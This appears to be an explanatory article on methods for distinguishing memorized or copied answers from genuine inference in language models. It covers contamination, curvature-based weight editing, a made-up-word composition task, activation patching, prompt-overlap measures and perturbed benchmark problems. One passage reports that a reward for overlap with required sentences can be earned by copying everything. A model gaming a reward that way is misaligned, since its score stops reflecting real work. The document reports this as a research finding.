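# Telling copied answers from reasoned ones in language models

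## What counts as copying and what counts as inference

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it answers a question by writing one fragment at a time. It may reach a correct answer by working it out, by reproducing an answer already in its prompt (the text a user or developer supplies), or by reproducing one it stored during training, when its developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to fit a very large body of text. The answer alone rarely shows which of these happened, so researchers alter the questions, search the training text and take measurements inside the model.

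Take a problem from GSM8K, a much-used collection of school arithmetic problems. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. How many do they have together? The correct answer is 260. A model could write "260" because the prompt contained a solved example with the same numbers. It could write it because the problem and its solution were in the training text, which is likely enough for a public collection. Or it could multiply 20 by 4, double the result and add up. Marking a thousand such answers instead of one does not help if all thousand are open to the same explanations. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, two models can give identical outputs for identical inputs and still compute them in radically different ways, one of them relying on brittle shortcuts. (A shortcut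 is a cue that yields the right answer without the steps that the question's author meant it to require.)

The difference matters in practice because people who take a high score as a sign of capability expect the model to handle new problems of the same kind. A stored answer of 260 is no evidence that it can solve the problem for the next flock. Test questions also leak into training text, which researchers call contamination, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which even one copy of a test in the training data inflated the score. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, but a reader learns little from checking those steps if the model had in effect already settled on its answer. In Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that users want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they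 can trust a system. In the same essay, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to talk about what the models can do. That is reasonable where someone can easily check each result, as with code that either runs or fails, but less reassuring where users have only past scores to go on.

### The scale from recitation to new combinations

A model copies when it reproduces an answer, exactly or closely, from the prompt, the training text or a document it found during the task. It infers when it produces an answer by combining given or known information through intermediate steps on which the answer depends. In pattern completion, which falls between the two, the model answers from learned associations or a familiar template, without reproducing a stored answer or taking steps specific to the problem.

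There is no sharp line between copying and inference. Verbatim reproduction is the clearest case of copying, but a copy need not be exact. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes evidence that models patch memories together from partly overlapping passages, so an answer can match no single training document and still be a kind of recitation. Using a familiar template is a step closer to inference. Suppose a model has met many versions of the sheep problem in which only Seattle's number changed. The total is always thirteen times that number (1 + 4 + 8), so the model could learn this association and answer 260 without computing how many sheep Charleston or Toulouse has. A model that applies a known procedure is closer still, because it computes those numbers by multiplying, doubling and adding, as its training text taught it to. Combining facts in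 a way that no remembered procedure lays out is the furthest from copying.

Applying a known procedure counts as inference. The model learned multiplication from its training text, but it calculated Toulouse's 160 from 80 instead of looking it up in that text. A different number in place of 80 would have led to a different total.

Some experimental evidence supports treating this as a continuum. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) estimated curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights are shifted slightly in a given direction. Directions that many kinds of text share still have high curvature when averaged over a large sample. Directions that serve single memorized passages differ from passage to passage, so they mostly cancel out in the average and look flat. The team deleted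 flat directions from part of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, and measured how much of its original accuracy it kept on different tasks.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Factual questions, no source supplied | 74–86% |
| Factual questions, source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

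In the sheep problem, one of Merullo and colleagues' own examples, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, down to 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized particular sums or whether exact calculation needs narrow, specialised machinery. A known procedure running on such machinery would still be inference, so the result doesn't show that arithmetic is mostly copying. The table orders tasks by how much they rely on specialised weights, which goes with memorization at the extreme but is ambiguous in the middle. The edit also affected facts unevenly. Accuracy fell by as much as 78 percent on the least common kinds, such as who runs a given company, but changed by only a few points on common ones, such as a country's largest city.

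### Memorization, comprehension and reasoning

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a taxonomy for people who design tests. It defines memorization as the capacity to reproduce or retrieve a previously seen sequence almost exactly, which typically works only if the wording changes little. Its example is a multiple-choice question asking for the name of the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which someone who had never met the term could not derive from the question. Comprehension is association that still works when the wording is paraphrased. For example, a question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options include a desert, a roadblock and "populated areas". Associating "people" with "populated" is enough to answer it.

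Reasoning they define as a search for a connection between the concepts in the question and those in the answer, by way of intermediate concepts. Formally, the system starts from an input *x* and passes through states

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁),

and it halts at the smallest *k* for which a test H(x, sₖ) = 1 shows that it has reached the goal. Having several steps is not sufficient. The state reached so far has to determine which operation comes next, and the number of steps has to depend on the input. Looking for a file on a computer works like this: what one folder contains decides which folder to open next, and the search stops when the file turns up. A recipe that always runs the same operations in the same order does not qualify.

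This is a strict standard. The sheep problem gives the multiplications in order, so solving it involves hardly any search, yet the answer plainly depends on the intermediate results 80 and 160. Solving it is inference, but arguably not reasoning in Nwadike and colleagues' sense. Their "comprehension" corresponds roughly to pattern completion, but also includes grokking, in which a network begins to get unseen cases right only long after it has fitted its training examples. Such a network may well have learned a general procedure. Their account of memorization concerns training text, so one has to add copying from the prompt.

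The taxonomy is most useful for thinking about contamination, because a question's place on the scale depends on what the model was trained on. A model trained on three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through a fourth. A model trained on ten thousand may solve the next one by what Nwadike and colleagues call "muscle memory", which the taxonomy classes as comprehension. If the test item itself was in the training data, the test measures memorization.

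Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of prediction from data. To make the case, Højer defines a language model as a function κ that takes a context *x* and returns a probability distribution κ(·|x) over the next fragment of text. If such a function reasoned, rewriting the context without changing its logic should barely change the predictions. For every such rewriting *t*, the distance between κ(·|x) and κ(·|t(x)) should stay below some small ε. Training does not enforce this. The model learns whatever regularities its data contain, and experiments keep finding violations.

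In that sense every output of a language model is inference, even a recited poem, so the word "inference" cannot distinguish reasoning from copying. The argument from κ is also limited because κ describes which outputs follow which inputs but leaves out the computation in between. A machine that adds and an enormous table of stored sums could have the same κ. Still, ε is worth measuring, and experiments that reword questions measure it.

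Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University has a working hypothesis, which he described to Quanta Magazine, that models perform "approximate retrieval" over their training text. He places this between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He does not dispute that the models get hard problems right.

People are a useful check on all these definitions because they also rely on memory. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. One scenario asked whether coffee on a table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. 79 percent of the people said colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when the coffee was changed to stew. The models tended to get the same items wrong as the people, although the strongest models did better overall (DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent correct, against 71 percent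 for the people). Studdiford and Lupyan note that for formal problems such as arithmetic, people often fall back on diagrams and on algorithms they once learned and carry out on paper. If a schoolchild doing long multiplication is making an inference, so is a model that runs the same remembered procedure. A mistake over an irrelevant detail also doesn't show that a system never reasons, since by that standard the 142 people never reason either.

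### How a model produces an answer, and how researchers look inside

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which every layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and another component that transforms the numbers at each position separately. The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. It yields one new token, which the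 program appends to the text before running the layers again.

A forward pass has only the weights and the text so far to draw on. A copied answer must therefore have come from training, by way of the weights, or from the text, by way of attention. (A document that the model fetches during a task becomes part of the text.)

The same loop explains why written reasoning can help. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and each written step is available to every later pass. Nwadike and colleagues draw here on theoretical results by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal. Because the stack has a fixed number of layers, a single pass cannot carry out a search whose length grows without limit. In an idealised setting, a model that can write as many intermediate tokens as it needs can simulate any computation of that many steps. A few steps may still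 fit inside one pass, and researchers call these unwritten steps latent reasoning, so a model that writes only "260" could still have inferred it.

Researchers study what happens in between by reading or changing the activations, the numbers that the model's layers compute. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read one piece of information from the activations. If a probe could read the number of sheep in Charleston, 80, before the model had written anything, that number would be present inside the model. The model might still not use it, and Barez and colleagues warn repeatedly against confusing presence with use.

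Ablation addresses use. The researcher switches off a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and sees what the model can no longer do. Barez and colleagues express the result as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ performance with it),

so a component whose removal halves accuracy scores 0.5. A score near zero is harder to read, because transformers often hold the same information in several places and another component may have filled in.

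Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but the activation at one layer and one position is replaced with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the two answers. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

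### How much an observation counts

An observation helps to separate copying from inference only so far as the two predict it with different probability. Bayes' rule puts this in a form that applies to every kind of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds, before the observation, that the model inferred its answer rather than copied it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the model inferred its answer, divided by the probability of the observation if the model copied it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, even if the observation looks impressive.

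*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same idea without the formula. In its experiments, models sometimes solved school mathematics problems with no written reasoning, which could mean latent reasoning or a memorized solution. To tell these apart, the researchers edited the questions. If a small edit changes the meaning, a model that reasons should change its answer, while one that recalls will tend to repeat the old answer. If the question is only paraphrased, a model that reasons should still give the same answer, but one that relies on recall may get it wrong.

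The probabilities in this example, which uses the sheep problem, are invented. The problem is public, so suppose the prior odds of inference are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The model answers 260, which has a probability of 0.90 if it infers and 0.95 if it copies. The ratio of inference to copying is about 0.95, so the odds fall to 0.24. More correct answers to the same question would not raise them, because a model that copies is slightly more likely to give those answers. Now suppose Seattle has 30 sheep instead of 20, which makes the correct total 390, and the model answers 390. If that answer has a probability of 0.85 under inference and 0.05 under copying, the ratio is 17, and the odds rise to about 4 to 1 in favour of inference, a probability of roughly 80 percent.

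The calculation compared inference only with copying, which overstates the evidence for inference. A model that had learned to multiply Seattle's number by thirteen would also answer 390. If this kind of pattern completion gives 390 with probability 0.70, the ratio between inference and pattern completion is only about 1.2. Distinguishing the two requires changing the relation, for example by giving Toulouse three times as many sheep as Charleston. With Seattle back at 20, the correct total is then 340, but a model that multiplies by thirteen would still answer 260. Repeating the earlier edit with 40 or 50 sheep would add little evidence, because a model that passes once for the wrong reason will probably pass again. The ratios from successive tests can be multiplied only if each one takes the earlier results into account.

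The simplest way to tell copying from inference is to ask a question on which they lead to different answers. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) introduces a task whose prompt contains both definitions and worked demonstrations. Applying the definitions leads to one answer and copying the nearest demonstration leads to another, so the model's answer is evidence of which it did.

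## Prompts in which copying and inference give different answers

Most prompts with worked examples cannot show whether a model copied its answer. Suppose a prompt labels a few film reviews as positive or negative, then asks for the label of a new review that closely resembles a positive example. The model would answer "positive" whether it copied that example's label or judged the new review. To tell copying from reasoning, researchers have to write a prompt in which copying the most similar example's answer would be wrong and the correct answer does not appear. If they also use invented words, the model is very unlikely to have memorized the answer in training.

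### The made-up-word task

A team at Scale AI and the University of Arizona built such prompts for *From Copying to Composition*. One of them contains these lines:

| Line in the prompt | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| small dap = dap-il | the ending for "small" |
| big trum = trum-or | the ending for "big" |
| one fen = fen-um | the ending for "one" |
| many pab = pab-nak | the ending for "many" |
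| small one gib = gib-il-um | a combination |
| small many vok = vok-il-nak | a combination |
| big one zud = zud-or-um | a combination |
| big many wug = | the question |

The combinations show that the ending for size comes before the ending for number. A model that applies the definitions finds that "big" takes -or and "many" takes -nak, and adds both to "wug" to get "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the endings from the closest example, "big one zud", which shares "big" with the question, writes "wug-or-um". The two answers differ only in the last ending, because the example has "one" where the question has "many". Every prompt has new words, new endings and a new missing combination, so a model can't solve the task with a fixed association between words and endings.

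The team compares the probabilities that a model gives to the two answers:

m = log p(rule) − log p(copy)

P(copy) = p(copy) ÷ (p(copy) + p(rule)) = σ(−m), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a model gives "wug-or-nak" a probability of 0.06 and "wug-or-um" 0.02. The margin m is then the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, and P(copy) is 0.25. Swapping the two probabilities makes m −1.10 and P(copy) 0.75. P(copy) leaves out the remaining 0.92 of the probability, which belongs to other continuations. The team therefore also recorded whether the correct form ranked first among the four possible pairs of endings, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance, and whether the model wrote the correct form when given no candidates.

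| Model (billions of weights) | P(copy) | Correct form ranked first | Correct form written freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 0.86 | 1% | 0% |
| Pythia (12) | 0.80 | 7% | 3% |
| OLMo-2 (1) | 0.58 | 11% | 1% |
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 0.50 | 34% | 6% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 0.21 | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3 (1.7) | 0.09 | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 0.00 | 100% | 93% |

Of the 17 models tested, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split, since the 12-billion-weight Pythia model copies and the far smaller Qwen3 1.7B composes. Within a family, size does seem to matter. P(copy) in the Qwen2.5 models falls from 0.86 to 0.49, 0.10 and 0.02 as they grow from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The free-writing column shows that a model with a low P(copy) can still fail. OLMo-2 7B clearly prefers the correct form to the copied one, but on 63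 percent of prompts it wrote a word with only one ending.

The team also tried arbitrary codes in place of the endings, and then real noun endings from Southern Quechua. A model might know the Quechua forms from training, so the team asked those questions again without the definitions and examples. Accuracy was then close to chance for every model but one, which the team left out of the comparison. The models ranked in roughly the same order in both versions, as long as each Quechua ending was a single token. With ordinary spelling, eight of the ten models tested ranked the correct form first on at most 10 percent of prompts, so some failures on this kind of task come from how the text is divided into tokens and have little to do with copying.

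### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

The team kept the prompt unchanged but blocked the attention heads from carrying information from chosen tokens to the answer position, then measured how much the margin m changed. In Pythia 2.8B, the average margin before blocking was −2.1, which corresponds to a copied form about eight times as probable as the correct one. Blocking the ending -um in the closest example raised the margin to +2.6, so the model now favored the correct form. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the word "many" in the question lowered the margin from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either model.

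The measure D is the size of the first effect minus the size of the second. It is positive when the closest example affects the answer more than the question does. D was around +2 in the Pythia models tested and between about −3 and −10 in the models that compose.

A large effect shows that the answer depends on the blocked words. As with ablation, a small effect is harder to interpret, in this case because information can take another route. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes this in a model that takes images as well as text. Blocking the direct route between two tokens left 99.7 percent of answers unchanged, and blocking the route through the tokens in between left 90.6 percent unchanged, since each block left the other route open. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), which applies the method to an alternative to the transformer, adds that blocking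 identifies which connections matter but doesn't show what information passes along them. Blocking is also artificial, so the disruption itself may cause some of the change.

An activation patching experiment replaced the activation at the word for the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. When the replacement called for a combination already in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote it 59 to 69 percent of the time. When it called for the missing combination, they wrote it at most 8 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for Qwen3 8B. The Pythia models evidently process the question well enough to select a form they can copy, but fail when they have to build one.

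### How composition develops in training

OLMo's developer publishes copies of its models saved at many points in training, so the team could estimate when OLMo-2 7B gained each ability. They counted an ability as present once a curve fitted to the scores crossed a set threshold.

| Event | Tokens of training text |
|---|---|
| Copies the requested word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right first ending when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
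| Writes half of the combinations already shown | 224 billion |
| Gives the right second ending when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Control shifts from the closest example to the question | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form on 15 percent of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

After the shift of control, the model still fails the test for roughly a trillion tokens before its accuracy rises, even though its answers already depend mainly on the question. Accuracy alone would not show this dependence. Training length may also partly explain why the Pythia models copy, because their training ended at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2 7B made the shift. It cannot be the whole reason, because OLMoE, another open model, was still below chance after 5 trillion tokens.

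Two models from other training runs, OLMo-3 7B and Comma, went through the changes in the same order. An older OLMo run did not: its accuracy passed chance at about 1.6 trillion tokens, but control wavered until 2.3 trillion. In OLMo-2 7B, the two events came at about the same time when codes replaced the endings. When the team trained a Pythia model directly on the task, both came within 20 steps. The order therefore seems to depend on how a model learns the task.

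In two experiments, interventions against copying did little to make a model compose. In the first, the team continued training SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, for about a billion tokens, penalising the ten attention heads that most favoured the copied answer whenever they attended to the closest ending. Their attention to that ending fell from about 0.3 to below 0.01. P(copy) ended near 0.57, and the model never wrote the missing form. The second intervention, on Pythia 2.8B, disrupted the model's induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text. The rate at which the model reproduced shown combinations fell from 81 to 56 percent, but its rate for the missing form rose only from 5 to 11 percent. Evidence that a model did not copy is therefore weak evidence that it inferred the answer.

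The models learned composition through practice. The team replaced 3 percent of the continued training text with documents that define endings and then use them to answer questions. SmolLM2-360M then wrote the missing form on 71 and 84 percent of prompts in two runs. Documents in which every requested combination already appeared on another word worked nearly as well (65 and 77 percent), so the model did not need practice on missing combinations. On the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, the practice documents raised the success rate in free writing to 99 percent, whereas natural passages that happen to define a term and use it later had no effect.

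The team gave five models of 7 to 8 billion weights the same practice. The models became nearly perfect on the made-up words but did not reliably improve on other tests of combining instructions, and some got worse. They do infer by the definition used here, since the answer depends on looking up two endings and joining them, but their procedure is tied to one format.

### Prompt text inside written reasoning

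A model that reasons before answering can also copy into its chain of thought. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured this with an overlap rate:

overlap = runs of *n* tokens in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt ÷ all runs of *n* tokens in the reasoning.

If we count words instead of tokens, the sheep problem's reasoning, "Seattle has 20 sheep so Charleston has 80 sheep", contains seven runs of three words. If the prompt contains "Seattle has 20 sheep", two of the seven match, an overlap of 29 percent. Runs of three often match only because the phrasing is common, so the researchers also used runs of ten, which rarely match by accident.

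Seven reasoning models were given arithmetic problems buried in irrelevant numerical text, and all seven copied more as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of three-token runs in the output that also appeared in the prompt rose from 20 to 30 percent in Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42 to 71 percent in Qwen-3.5-Plus. With 64,000-token prompts, more than half of the ten-token runs in Qwen3.5-9B's output came straight from the prompt.

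Heavy copying was correlated with failure. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers grouped problems by the number of operations required, to control for difficulty. Three of the seven groups are below, with ten-token overlap and the number of problems in brackets.

| Operations | Overlap under 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62.5% correct (104) | 68.8% (372) | 6.2% (48) | 0% (4) |
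| 15 | 57.9% (19) | 53.4% (58) | 25.0% (8) | 0% (2) |
| 20 | 52.4% (21) | 53.8% (52) | 16.7% (12) | 0% (2) |

In six of the seven groups, accuracy was higher at an overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 than below 0.2, and it collapsed only above 0.4. Only 16 problems in all reached 0.6, so the last column has little data. The direction of cause is also uncertain. A model may copy more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, but copying can also do harm by using up the space for reasoning. In two Qwen models, most of the traces with the heaviest copying hit the length limit.

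Fang and colleagues also examined which text the models copied. They knew which sentences each problem required, so they could divide the overlap with those sentences by the overlap with everything else. Correct answers had the higher ratio in DeepSeek-V3.2 and in five of the six other models. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied too little for the ratio to be very informative. They then trained models with a reward for overlap with the required sentences. Used alone, this reward worked less well than rewarding only correct answers, because a model can also earn it by copying everything. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 61.9 on long-document tests with the overlap reward and 70.2 with the correct-answer reward. When the researchers added a penalty for copying irrelevant text, the average rose to 74.8.

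Restating the question seems to be a useful kind of copying. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, found a restatement at the start of 71 to 86 percent of the reasoning traces that three open models wrote for GSM8K. To test its effect, they took traces that had led to wrong answers, cut them in half, and let the model continue either directly or after an inserted phrase about looking back at the question. The phrase raised the share of correct answers from 15.9 to 26.2 percent in one reasoning model and from 21.3 to 29.3 percent in another. A base model without reasoning training did not improve. They did not test a neutral phrase, so the interruption may account for part of the gain. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also suggests that restatement is useful. When models reasoned step by step, giving them the prompt twice made no significant difference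 in 22 of 28 tests, which fits with their already repeating parts of it themselves.

Quoting a premise is part of an inference when a later step uses it to reach something that is not in the prompt, as when "20 sheep" leads to 80. The quotation replaces inference when it is itself the answer, or when nothing later depends on it. Overlap cannot distinguish these cases, because a trace that quotes Seattle's 20 and then uses it scores the same as one that quotes the number and ignores it. Low overlap does not indicate inference either. In one example from Fang and colleagues, a trace with no overlap consisted mostly of a single word, repeated until the model ran out of space.

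For some tasks, a model should copy. A doctor who asks what a guideline says wants the guideline's words. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, measured copying in two ways in answers to questions about supplied documents. Coverage is the share of the answer that lies in copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer, so longer fragments raise it more. A ten-word answer with copied fragments of four and two words has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of (16 + 4) ÷ 10 = 2.0. With a single fragment of six words, coverage is still 0.6 but density is 3.6. Across six models, those that copied more made fewer statements that the documents did not support. A high copying score is evidence that an answer is faithful to its source, but not that the model drew inferences from it.

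### The same question with and without its context

A model may also ignore the passage it is given and answer from memory. The simplest check is to withhold the passage. *MGAL* (2026), a test with long documents in several languages, did this with 12 models, and average accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.31. The questions that models could still answer were about well-known facts, such as the 2030 target date for malaria goals. Asked how many obstacles a document described, a model without the text answered "many", but the correct answer was "two".

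The drop shows that the documents mattered a great deal, but the other 0.31 did not necessarily come from memory when the document was present, because a model that knows a fact may still take it from the document. Accuracy without the document can stay above chance even when the questions are new. *OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions from recent news, and small models without the article still beat the 25 percent expected from guessing because they already knew the background of long-running stories.

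Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, makes the comparison more exact by running each question in four ways: with no evidence, with the full text, with passages picked by a search program, and with only the passages known to be needed. The share of the possible benefit that a model obtains is

R = (S_c − S_no) ÷ (S_oracle − S_no),

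where S_c is the score with the full text or the search results, S_no the score without evidence, and S_oracle the score with only the needed passages. Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full text and 0.70 with the needed passages. If the first scores 0.10 without evidence, it obtains 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 83 percent, of the benefit. If the second scores 0.50 without evidence, it obtains 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50 percent. The measure is invalid when the needed passages do not raise the score. Xia presents it as a measure of behaviour that does not identify the computation behind an individual answer.

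When a model's stored answer matches the passage's, withholding the passage cannot reveal which one the model used, so some researchers make the two disagree. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) first obtains the model's stored answer by asking each question without a passage, then supplies a passage with a contradictory answer and checks which answer the model assigns the higher probability. Qwen3-8B favoured the passage's answer on 88 percent of the questions in one collection and 98 percent in another. *Contrast Matters* (2026) also tests the model with an unrelated context. If the model predicts the same thing with that context as with none, the prediction probably comes from its weights.

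Long and colleagues extended the comparison to every step of a chain of thought. They ran each question with and without its context and recorded the most probable tokens at each position. They counted a token as contextual knowledge if it occurred in the context, and as stored knowledge if the model preferred it in the run without context. The labels are rough, since a word can occur in the context and still come from memory.

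All these comparisons test where the information came from, not what the model did with it. If a document raises the score, the model may have copied one sentence from the document or combined two.

### How far the results reach

The made-up-word task is a clean test because it is artificial, but the narrow gains from practice suggest that success on it is weak evidence of how well a model uses prompts in other ways. *ICLWorld* (2026) applies the same logic in a richer setting. It gives agents, which are models that act on a computer or control a robot, one of three versions of a rule. Each version requires different behaviour in the same situation, so an agent that always behaves the same way can satisfy at most one.

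The 17 models in *From Copying to Composition* have between 0.4 billion and 13 billion weights and are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026. Outsiders cannot block attention in most commercial models because they lack access to the internals. Anyone could still give those models the prompts and read the answers. The scoring also does not allow a chain of thought, so the results apply only when a model answers immediately.

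When there are only two answers to compare, a model that simply favoured frequent endings would also look like one that copies the closest example. The copied ending is always the more frequent of the two in the prompt, because one combination is always missing. In one prompt that the team prints in full, the copied ending occurs six times and the correct ending four times. Blocking the closest ending does not show which explanation is right, because each ending is then visible four times and neither is more frequent.

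Every piece of "wug-or-nak" occurs in the prompt. A model that composes it copies the word from the question and each ending from an earlier line, and only has to select the pieces and join them. P(copy) therefore distinguishes a model that reuses a whole pattern from one that selects and joins parts, but the second model also copies each part.

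## Familiar problems with details changed

The made-up-word task uses words that no model has seen, so a model can't answer from memory. To test a model on existing problems, such as those in GSM8K, researchers can instead change a detail and see whether the answer changes with it, as in the earlier example with 30 sheep. Some changes reveal more than others. The table extends that example to four kinds of change and gives the total that each way of answering would produce.

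| Change | Example | Working it out | Stored answer | Learned "times thirteen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Goats on three farms | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Numbers | Seattle has 30 sheep | 390 | 260 | 390 |
| Rules | Toulouse has three times as many as Charleston | 340 | 260 | 260 |
| Size | A fourth city has twice as many as Toulouse | 580 | 260 | 260 |

Rewording a problem does not change its answer, so a model that recognises the problem can still answer correctly from memory. Changing the rules or making the problem larger exposes a model that relies on a memorised answer or a learned template, but these changes are also the most likely to make the problem harder.

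### New numbers in school arithmetic

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers. The 25 models tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the paper concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives every template its own difficulty, because 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent problems. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in only eight models, where chance alone would produce about one. The other twelve may still do worse on the variants, since a drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 originals. The agreement among the 25 models is also weaker evidence than it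 seems, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those were slightly easier than the variants, every model would do worse on the variants.

There was in fact such a difference. The numbers in the variants tended to be larger, although the original paper had stated that their range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the load of numbers in a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

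summed over the whole numbers *n* written in digits. Seattle's 20 sheep add 1.3 to γ, and 200 sheep would add 2.3. Once the analysis allowed for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, it disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the sums, which points to trouble with calculation. For two others, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the team found no explanation except patterns learned in training.

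All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, so the retest does not show how current systems would do on GSM-Symbolic. Most of the evidence on stronger models comes from logic puzzles.

### A score for memorization

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which. Changing one statement can reverse the answer while leaving the reasoning about as hard. Suppose Zoe says "Oliver is a knave" and Oliver says "we are both knights". If Zoe were a knave, Oliver would be a knight, and his statement would make Zoe a knight too, a contradiction. So Zoe is a knight and Oliver is a knave. If Oliver instead says "at least one of us is a knave", he can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true. So Oliver is a knight, which makes Zoe's statement false and Zoe a knave.

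Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote software that generates and solves such puzzles for two to eight people. It can replace one statement, or part of one, and check that the solution changes. It can also alter only the language, for example the people's names or the order of the statements. Their memorization score is

M = A × (1 − C),

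where A is the share of puzzles that the model solves and C is the share of those that it still solves after the change. M is therefore the share of all puzzles that the model solves only in their original form. Three invented models, each tested on 100 puzzles, show how it behaves.

| Solved | Still solved after the change | A | C | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
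| 10 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The model in the last row scores low because it solves hardly anything, so a low M is a good sign only when A is high. An unreliable model gets a positive score even if it has memorized nothing. If it solves each version of a puzzle with probability *p*, independently of the other version, M is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when *p* is 0.7 and never exceeds 0.25.

Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. M reached about 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles. If the changed puzzles were as hard as the originals, unreliability alone could produce at most about half that. M was generally lower on puzzles from the same generator that the models had not trained on. This difference is better evidence of stored answers than the high score on the training puzzles, because the two sets differ only in whether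 the models had seen them.

When one change defined knights as the liars, accuracy fell almost to zero, and M for Llama-3-8B was about 0.8. The researchers suggest that the model ignored the new definition because it associates knights with honesty. If so, the errors came from pattern completion and not from a stored solution.

The models also became better at new puzzles as they memorized old ones. GPT-4o-mini solved almost none of the eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52 percent of unseen ones. There are 256 ways to label eight people as knights or knaves, so guessing would succeed about 0.4 percent of the time. Training on puzzles of one size usually helped with other sizes too.

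As Llama-3-8B trained, M rose even though the model failed a smaller share of the training puzzles it had solved once those puzzles were changed. This is possible because M is that share multiplied by accuracy. If a model solves 40 percent of the puzzles and fails 60 percent of those after the change, M is 0.24. If it later solves 90 percent and fails 40 percent of those, M is 0.36, although its solutions have become more robust.

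To separate the two effects further, the team trained Llama-3-8B on puzzles whose answers each gave at least one person the wrong role. The model still improved on new puzzles, which it could not have done by reproducing the answers it had seen. It could still learn from these answers because the other roles in them could be correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when the answers to its five-person training puzzles were all wrong, but it did when at most half were.

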